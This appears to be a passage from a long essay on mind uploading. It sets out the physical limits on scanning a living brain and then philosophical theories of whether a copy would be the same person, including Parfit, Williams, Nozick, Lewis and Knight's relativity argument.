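Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is the obvious candidate for Monday's scan because it is harmless and covers the whole brain. The best scanners for people distinguish details of about half a millimetre, and a cube of tissue that wide contains thousands of neurons. The signal comes from water molecules, which move during the measurement. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, estimate that this movement limits the resolution to about 40 micrometres. In the cortex of a mouse, a cube that wide holds around six neurons and 60,000 synapses.

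Visible light has a short enough wavelength to show single neurons, but brain tissue scatters it within 25 to 200 micrometres. Microscopes that use infrared light can see a little over a millimetre deep, but a human brain is about 93 millimetres high. These microscopes also need a window in the skull and usually neurons with added genes that make them glow. The amount of light is limited too, because brain tissue can tolerate only about two degrees of warming. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that lighting up every neuron in a mouse's brain this way would overheat it in all but very short experiments. Ultrasound travels further, but the frequencies that could show single cells fade quickly in tissue and even faster in bone.

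X-rays pass through the whole head and could in principle show synapses, but the radiation dose is a problem because it rises with the fourth power of the improvement in resolution. A feature half as wide and half as thick changes the beam only half as much, so distinguishing it from chance variation takes four times as many photons. Those photons also have to pass through a quarter of the area, so the dose is 16 times as large.

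*Relative merits and limiting factors for x-ray and electron microscopy* mentions an experiment that used about 9,200 photons per square nanometre to see details of just under 20 nanometres in a frozen cell. The dose was roughly 3 × 10⁷ gray, where one gray is one joule absorbed per kilogram. A whole-body dose of 4.5 gray kills half of the people who receive it. Because the required dose rises as the inverse fourth power of the size of the detail, a scan at 4.5 gray could show nothing much smaller than a micrometre. Even at 130 gray, which incapacitates a pig at once, the limit would be about 0.4 micrometres, eight times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. Heavy metal stains would improve the contrast and lower the dose, but osmium, one such stain, is poisonous.

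Scanning with electrons would also be lethal, since by the same calculations a single 100-kilovolt electron per square nanometre delivers 32,000 gray, about 7,000 times the lethal dose.

For these reasons, X-ray maps of brain tissue have so far used dead, prepared samples. *Quantifying mesoscale neuroanatomy using X-ray microtomography* (2016) reports a dose of about 3,000 gray for a sample no more than a few millimetres across. The international SYNAPSE project plans to X-ray an entire human brain in slices two or three millimetres thick, at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres, which is too coarse to show individual synapses. According to *Advanced Brain Tissue Imaging with Data-Consistent Diffusion Priors in Laminographic X-Ray Nanoimaging* (2026), imaging millimetres of tissue in enough detail to show synapses remains very difficult.

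None of these limits comes from the no-cloning theorem. The theorem applies equally to a slice of dead tissue, yet microscopes read the wiring there without difficulty. The woman's synapses can't be read while she is alive because the probes that could show them carry enough energy to kill her.

### Putting the instruments inside

The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote in 1997 that no law of physics rules out harmless instruments small enough to fit between neurons and transmit their readings. Today's instruments are far from that. A Neuropixels probe, a fine silicon needle, has recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once during surgery. A Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes.

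An electrode can detect neurons only within about 130 micrometres. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that a mouse brain would need at least 130,000 recording sites, even if software could perfectly separate the neurons that each site detects. At the same spacing, a human brain would need about 360 million. They assume as a first guess that implants must displace less than 1 per cent of the brain, or 12 cubic centimetres in the woman's case. The electrodes would record which neurons fired and when, but the team would have to infer the synapses from that.

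Engineers have also proposed "neural dust", wireless sensors powered by ultrasound. Each would be 50 to 100 micrometres across, larger than the body of a typical neuron. The nanorobots that Aaronson imagines would have to be thousands of times smaller in volume to get near most synapses without pushing tissue aside.

Another way to collect the information would be to replace the brain piece by piece, as Moravec's robot surgeon does. Each chip would have to learn how a neuron responds before taking over from it. Once chips had replaced the whole brain, the team could read them like any other digital machine and make as many copies as they wanted. But the woman who sat down to breakfast would then have a silicon brain too, so the method would still destroy the original. It would also take about 2,700 years at one neuron a second.

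### Learning a person from the outside

The team could also train a model on what the woman says and does, without reading her brain in detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up.

The amount of data explains why. Someone who wrote a thousand words every day for 80 years would leave about 175 megabytes of text. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, and storing their strengths alone, at one byte each, would take at least 100 terabytes, more than half a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model can learn what people have in common from everyone else's writing. But it can't learn from that writing what happened to the woman on a particular afternoon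 when she was six.

Recording her brain as well would add information, but less than one might hope. Researchers have scanned some volunteers for up to 200 hours with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow. The signal takes around ten seconds to rise and fall, so a single picture can reflect more than 20 spoken words. In one of the largest simulations so far, Lu and colleagues modelled 86 billion simple neurons and adjusted them to match such scans. The correlation between the simulated and real signals reached 0.75 across the cortex. But the team used MRI data to set the probabilities of connections between neurons, so the model did not reproduce any person's actual synapses.

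A model trained this way might be good enough to fool her friends and relatives, like Aaronson's "mockup". It would be a behavioural copy, and any parts of her life that never showed in her behaviour or her scans would be missing or invented.

### Preserving the brain first

Some people hope to preserve a person's brain at death and scan it when the technology is ready. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, scientists now consider human brain emulation "a matter of when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

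Hayworth helped found the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offered prizes for keeping the fine structure of a mammal's brain intact. In 2018 the foundation gave its prize for large mammals to 21st Century Medicine, whose researchers had pumped the fixative glutaraldehyde through a pig's brain and then stored it at about −135 °C. Electron microscope images of the tissue showed well-preserved synapses.

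The fixative has to reach the tissue before lack of oxygen damages it. The method is also fatal, so it could not help someone who wanted to survive the procedure. Images of intact synapses are evidence that the wiring survives, but they can't show whether the brain has also kept all the molecular details that Jones thinks a copy would need.

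## Would the copy be the same person?

Suppose the team gets past every obstacle, and the machine they switch on while the woman eats breakfast has both her memories and real feelings. Whether the machine is her depends on what it takes for a person to go on existing, which no instrument can measure.

The woman at breakfast and the machine can't both be the person whom the team scanned, because numerical identity is transitive. If Bertie was the philosopher Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was the author. Likewise, if the woman and the machine were both the person scanned, the woman would be the machine. But they are two different things, since she is in her kitchen while it is in a laboratory across town, and it feels nothing when she burns her tongue.

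If a woman's mind is scanned on Monday and copied into a machine, and she survives, there are four possible answers to who the original person is now. It could be only the woman, only the machine, or neither, or there could already have been two people in the scanner on Monday. Hardly anyone would choose the machine alone, but philosophers have defended the other three answers.

### Guy Fawkes twice

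In 1957 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles who seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, the conspirator who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) reproduces the passage. Everything Charles says that historians can check is right, and the rest explains things that had puzzled them. Williams thought we should still not say that Charles is Fawkes, because the same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, since Fawkes would then be in two places at once, and nothing favours one brother over the other. Williams thought it best to say that neither is Fawkes and that both have become like him. He saw no reason to describe Charles differently if only Charles had changed.

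This is the reduplication argument, which led Williams to think that a person can't go on existing without the same body. On his view, the woman who went home on Monday is the person the team scanned, because she has the same body and the machine has no part of it. The machine is someone new, who wrongly believes that it grew up in her childhood home.

Eric Olson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, defends a related view called animalism, which holds that people are biological organisms. His main argument is that a human animal is sitting in the woman's chair and thinking with her brain, so if she were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair even without a copy.

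Both views have trouble with brain transplants. If surgeons put the woman's brain into another body, most animalists have to say that she stays behind with an empty head, while somebody else wakes up with her memories. Olson accepts that this objection has force but thinks other considerations outweigh it.

Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) asks whether a body could also divide so that each half kept working, in which case reduplication would be a problem for every theory. According to Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999), Williams took up this objection in a later essay. He answered that anyone who traced the body's history would find the division, whereas nothing in Charles's history would reveal Robert. The scan doesn't divide the woman's body, so this problem doesn't arise for her.

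### Continuity without branching

Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century think personal identity depends on some kind of psychological continuity. On the simplest version, you are whoever's experiences you can remember, but this makes identity non-transitive. Olson's example is a student who pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers being a lawyer but has forgotten her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the student is not the old woman.

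Parfit (1984) fixed this in *Reasons and Persons*. He counted other direct connections besides memories, such as carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections, so the old woman is continuous with the student through the lawyer.

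A chain of continuity can fork, so philosophers who want continuity to amount to identity usually add that it must not branch. Whether the woman is still the person who was scanned then depends on what may cause the continuity. On Parfit's narrow version, it must have its normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain. The machine then doesn't count, and the woman is the person who was scanned. On his wide version, any reliable cause will do, including a good scanner. Both she and the machine then continue the scanned person, so the chain has branched and neither of them is that person. Olson points out that, on this view, copying someone's brain state into another brain would kill the original person even if it did no damage to their brain.

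The delay before the machine wakes makes this stranger. Yi (2013), in *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity*, asks how many people there are when one successor comes into being later than the other, as the machine does. On Monday evening the woman is the only successor. If branching begins when the machine wakes, the scanned person goes home, sleeps, and stops existing during breakfast, when a technician across town switches the machine on. Somebody else finishes the meal and notices no change. The scanned person would have lived longer if the technician had switched the machine on later.

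Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory avoids this result. In his view, a person continues as whoever is most closely continuous with them, provided that the link is close enough, but does not survive if two candidates tie. The woman has the same body, brain and memories as the person in the scanner, while the machine has only the memories, so she is the closest continuer. But if she had died in a car crash on Monday night, the machine might have been the closest continuer on Tuesday. The theory could therefore make the machine's identity depend on whether she died in the crash.

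### One past, two people

David Lewis kept the logic of identity while allowing both the woman and the machine to survive. He held that people have parts in time as well as in space, so that your childhood is a part of you in roughly the way your arm is. Two people can share their early parts, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this account, two people were lying in the scanner, and the voice that said "I'm nervous" belonged to both. One of them went home, and the other's next experience was of waking in the laboratory on Tuesday.

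A drawback of this view is that the number of people in the room on Monday depends on what the team does later. If they eventually run a thousand copies, 1,001 people were in the scanner. This is a very odd way to count, though it doesn't require the future to change the past, any more than calling a baby a future president does. The view also requires temporal parts, which many philosophers reject.

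Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, which he proposed with uploading in mind, holds that a person's consciousness continues wherever their psychological structure does, even if that means in two streams. The woman and the machine would each be the scanned person without being each other. This probably matches what many people feel about the case, but it gives up the transitivity of identity. A relation that can link one person to two different people is continuity rather than identity, and Parfit can accept that both of them continue the scanned person.

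Another way to allow branching is to treat a person like a novel, which can exist in many printed copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses this distinction between a type (the novel) and its tokens (the copies) to address legal and moral responsibility. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects like novels, and that it is therefore incompatible with the leading theories of identity, which treat a mind as a particular thing. He is arguing against Chalmers, who defends uploading without treating minds as abstract. The comparison fits memories and character well but pain badly, because when the woman burns her tongue, the pain belongs to one particular person.

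### Does it matter who is who?

In Parfit's own version of the woman's case, a man has often travelled to Mars by a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica there. One day he presses the button and nothing happens. The attendant explains that a new scanner has recorded his blueprint without destroying him, and that he can soon talk to himself on Mars. "If I'm here I can't also be on Mars," he replies. Then he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within days. His replica appears on a screen, promises to look after his wife and children, and offers to finish his book.

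Parfit agrees that the replica is not the man on Earth, since the replica will feel nothing when the heart attack comes. But he denies that the man's prospects are nearly as bad as ordinary death. He argues from a different operation. People can live with only one hemisphere of the brain, so suppose surgeons transplant each half of a woman's brain into a different body. If only one transplant worked, she would survive. If both worked, she couldn't be both of the resulting people, yet it is hard to see how a second success could turn survival into death. Parfit (1993) concludes that identity isn't what matters in survival, because identity can hold only between one person and one person, while what matters need not be limited in this way.

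Parfit also argues that questions about identity sometimes have no answer. In one of his examples, surgeons replace a man's cells, a few at a time, with cells like those Greta Garbo had at 30. He is still himself after the first few replacements, but once all his cells have been replaced, he is gone and there is a replica of Garbo. Parfit finds it incredible that one extra cell somewhere in the middle could determine whether the man survives. He compares such cases to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the same members. Someone who knows all the facts about the meetings and the rules can still ask whether it is the same club, but there is nothing more to find out.

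The woman's relation to the machine is not an empty question of this kind, because Parfit accepts that when two lives overlap, it makes a real difference which of them will feel a pain. But he asks her to give up the belief that her own future has a special importance that the machine's lacks. On his view, if she learned on Tuesday that she would die on Friday, she should take a great deal of comfort from the machine's existence. This is hard to accept, and even in Parfit's own story the replica's promises console the dying man only a little. Parfit would answer that the man's fear depends on believing in some further fact about himself, such as a soul, for which there is no good evidence. Parfit may be right, but few people could live by his view.

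### If the scan had killed her

Some people use the woman's case to argue that uploading can never save anyone, even if it destroys the original:

1. When the woman survives the scan, the machine is not her.
2. If the scan had killed her, the team would have built the machine in exactly the same way.
3. Whether the machine is her depends only on how it came from her, and not on whether a rival is alive somewhere else.
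4. So if the scan had killed her, the machine would still not have been her.

According to Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023), most of us think that a traveller whom a machine dematerialises on Earth and rebuilds on Mars has made the journey. But if the machine leaves the traveller intact on Earth, most of us call the person on Mars a copy, even though the machine builds that person in the same way.

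Animalists can accept the whole argument. Those who think that continuity must not branch reject step 3. Nozick defended this view with the example of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers scattered by the Nazis. If a few members kept meeting in Istanbul and all the others had died, the Istanbul group would be the Vienna Circle. If a larger group had kept meeting in America, the Istanbul group would not be the Vienna Circle, even though nothing in Istanbul was different. A person can be psychologically continuous with several successors but identical to only one, so a theory that defines identity by psychological continuity has to take rival successors into account.

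Step 3 is still more plausible for people than for discussion groups, because it is strange that whether a machine is the woman could depend on events it never hears about. Parfit avoids the problem by holding that, once the original is gone, whether the replica is her or just exactly like her is an empty question. The argument doesn't show that destructive copying is as bad as death, since someone can accept its conclusion and deny that identity is what matters.

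Philosophers are divided. The 2020 survey in which about a third accepted functionalism also asked whether a teletransporter that rebuilds people from new matter would be survival or death. Those who accepted or leaned toward an answer split as follows:

| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, new matter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Brain replaced by a digital emulation | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

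On personal identity, 43.7 per cent favoured a psychological view, 19.1 per cent favoured a biological one, and 14.9 per cent thought that identity involves some further fact. More people accept a psychological view than expect to survive the teletransporter, possibly because some of them think psychological continuity must have its normal cause. The lower figure for uploading may partly reflect doubts about whether a computer could be conscious. Neither the teletransporter question nor the uploading question was about a copy made while the original lives on.

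Carroll (2009) reported in *Who Are You?* that 36.1 per cent of respondents in an earlier poll chose survival in the teletransporter and 31.1 per cent chose death. That poll covered a smaller and more selective group of departments, so the difference between the two polls isn't good evidence that philosophers have changed their minds.

### Counting copies

A theory of identity should also tell the woman what to expect. Olson describes a machine that scans someone who steps into one box and builds a perfect duplicate in an identical box beside it. Both people wake after a moment's unconsciousness, each sure of being the original, and neither can find out who is right. On Tuesday the woman can tell that she is the original, because she remembers her journey home. But suppose the team plans to run nine copies, each of which will wake with its eyes closed, remembering the scanner as if it had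 been there a second ago. If she thinks about this while lying in the scanner with her eyes closed, how sure should she be that it is Monday?

If she counts brains and machines, only one of the ten candidates is the original, so she might put her chance of being it at one in ten. But the philosopher Arnold Zuboff thinks that a single experience can occur in many brains. If the nine machines run the same program on the same inputs, he would count all nine as having one experience, and one in two might then seem more reasonable.

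It isn't clear how to count the machines either. Some safety-critical computers run every calculation on three processors and take a majority vote, in case one fails. It seems absurd that this would make three people out of one copy, or that someone would die whenever a processor broke. Yet if the processors were in different cities and received different news, there would plausibly be three people. It's hard to say when one person would become three, and the woman can't calculate her odds without deciding.

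### Andrew Knight's argument from relativity

Some people think these puzzles are a reason to believe that minds can't be copied, and Knight has tried to turn this into a proof. The version in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (Knight, 2020) makes two assumptions. The first is that some physical state is sufficient to produce a particular person's conscious state, and that whatever it develops into will still be that person. The second is that someone can create that physical state again elsewhere without stopping other instances of it from developing.

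He then supposes that someone records the state of a woman called Alice, destroys the original and creates two copies. Say that the copies are at stations 20 light-minutes apart and run for one minute, so that no signal can pass between them in that time. By the first assumption, each copy on its own would be Alice. Random quantum events soon give the two copies different experiences. Knight sees three possibilities for what Alice experiences:

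- Neither stream. But each copy would have been enough by itself, and nothing at one station can affect the other in time.
- Both streams. But then what Alice experiences at one station would depend on events at the other, which would require an influence faster than light.
- Only one. But nothing could select it. Even "whichever copy started first" won't work, because relativity sets no agreed order.

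He rejects all three, so he concludes that conscious states can't be copied. He also gives a version of the argument for copies made one after another, which is closer to the woman's case. Her experience on Monday evening would have to depend on whether the team switches on the machine on Tuesday, so the future would affect the past.

The weak point is the second possibility, that Alice experiences both. This could mean that one mind experiences two streams together, which relativity does rule out. It could also mean that there are now two streams, each continuing Alice's earlier life, which requires no signal. Lewis, Cerullo and Parfit all accept some form of the second reading and disagree only about whether to call it identity.

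The argument also seems to prove too much. Knight sets aside Parfit's thought experiments because they assume that brains can be copied, which is the point in dispute. But dividing a brain into its two hemispheres doesn't copy it. If surgeons transplanted the halves and sent the two patients to stations 20 light-minutes apart, the same three possibilities would arise, and the same reasoning would show that the two halves couldn't both remain conscious, yet relativity can hardly forbid such an operation.

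Knight expects most critics to attack his belief in a lasting self, and defends it in two ways. First, he argues that a scientist who didn't expect to be the same person throughout an experiment would have no reason to trust the result. But research teams often hand experiments over from one person to another, and rely on memories and records. His second defence is a thought experiment in which you can spend a week in Tahiti for $10,000, or send an exact copy of yourself for $6,000 while you lie under anaesthetic. Most people would ask which trip *they* would experience. This is good evidence that people believe in a lasting self, but weaker evidence that the belief is true.

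Knight states the result more carefully in the abstract of his journal article, *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, where he says that the kind of identity people associate with consciousness is incompatible with copying. A reader who finds copying more credible than that kind of identity could accept this result and reject the identity instead.

### Does every mind contain its whole history?

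Knight's earlier paper on the subject relies on what he calls the Unique History Theorem, which states that a person can reach a given conscious state from an earlier one by only one route. He imagines a man who is watching a lottery draw and wants to be sure of winning, so he has someone directly create the state of mind he would be in after seeing all his numbers come up. Knight argues that this can't work, because a newly assembled mind has not lived through the draw. If he is right, nobody can build, reset or copy a conscious mind, and no computer program can be conscious, because anyone can run a program twice.

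One premise of Knight's argument is that two identical physical states would produce the same experience of the same person, since any difference between them would have to be non-physical. But location and cause are physical facts, and they are enough to make two matching coins separate objects. Conscious Entities' *Downloading Hauskeller* gives an example from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller: if two people reading *Ulysses* have identical mental contents for a moment, they don't become one person. Knight's fallback is that the puzzles disappear anyway if the copy is someone else, but this doesn't support his claim about computers, because the same program might produce a new conscious person each time it ran.

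Another premise is that a physical state records its own history. If a quantum measurement could have given result A or result B, Knight says, the states that follow from A and from B can never become the same, or the measurement would not have happened. This is correct for a completely isolated system, as the overlap proof of the no-cloning theorem implies, but brains aren't isolated. When a computer overwrites a bit with 0, the memory cell ends up in the same state whether it held 0 or 1 before, and the difference goes into the surroundings as heat.

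Knight knows that the records spread beyond the brain. He thinks a carpenter's experience of watching a digger level a building site depends on correlations between the carpenter's brain and tons of dirt that actually moved. But according to quantum theory, nothing that happens to the dirt afterwards can change the odds of any measurement on the carpenter's brain alone, unless some influence reaches him from the site. If Knight is right, the carpenter's experience depends on something that no examination of his brain could reveal and that makes no difference to what he says or does.

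The step from physical states to conscious ones is also uncertain. Knight grants that many different physical states might produce the same experience. He suspects that physics forbids someone from seeing a letter flash on a screen and then losing every conscious trace of it, but he admits he has not shown this, and he limits the theorem to histories longer than a second or two. People seem to lose such traces all the time. Parfit, for example, remarks that he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning.

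Knight could well be right that two very different lives would never, in practice, lead to exactly the same state of mind. His example is a taxpayer whose life goes in a different direction depending on whether a random computer error produces a $1,000 refund or a demand for $1,000. But his point concerns how minds come about naturally, and it doesn't rule out copying one, just as a novel can be photocopied even though no two novelists would ever independently write the same one.

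Knight doesn't claim to know what prevents copying. He suggests that the no-cloning theorem might prevent it, or that the necessary information might be in distant particles that no one can reach. He is therefore inferring an unknown physical obstacle from the puzzles about identity, which is the kind of reasoning Aaronson warned against.

### What the no-cloning theorem would change

If being the woman did require having her exact quantum state, two people could never both have a perfect claim to be her, as in Aaronson's answer to the puzzle of the leftover original. The ban on branching would be a law of nature, not a clause philosophers added to save their theory.

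But an identity this exact would not last a second in a living brain. Any believable theory has to let her change, and it then also has to deal with machines that resemble her closely without being perfect copies. By Parfit's standard, a machine with nine tenths of the connections that normally link one day to the next would easily count as strongly connected to the woman in the scanner, and it would remember far more of that Monday than she will in twenty years.

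The same problem arises within quantum theory. If her identity depended on one qubit, the best symmetrical copier would produce two qubits, each with a fidelity of 5/6 to the original. A theory of identity that tolerated that much damage would have two equally good candidates and no reason to prefer either, while a stricter theory would have to say that the copier had killed her. Williams's brothers have much less in common with Guy Fawkes, since neither has any atoms from his brain, but they raise the same puzzle because both remember his life.
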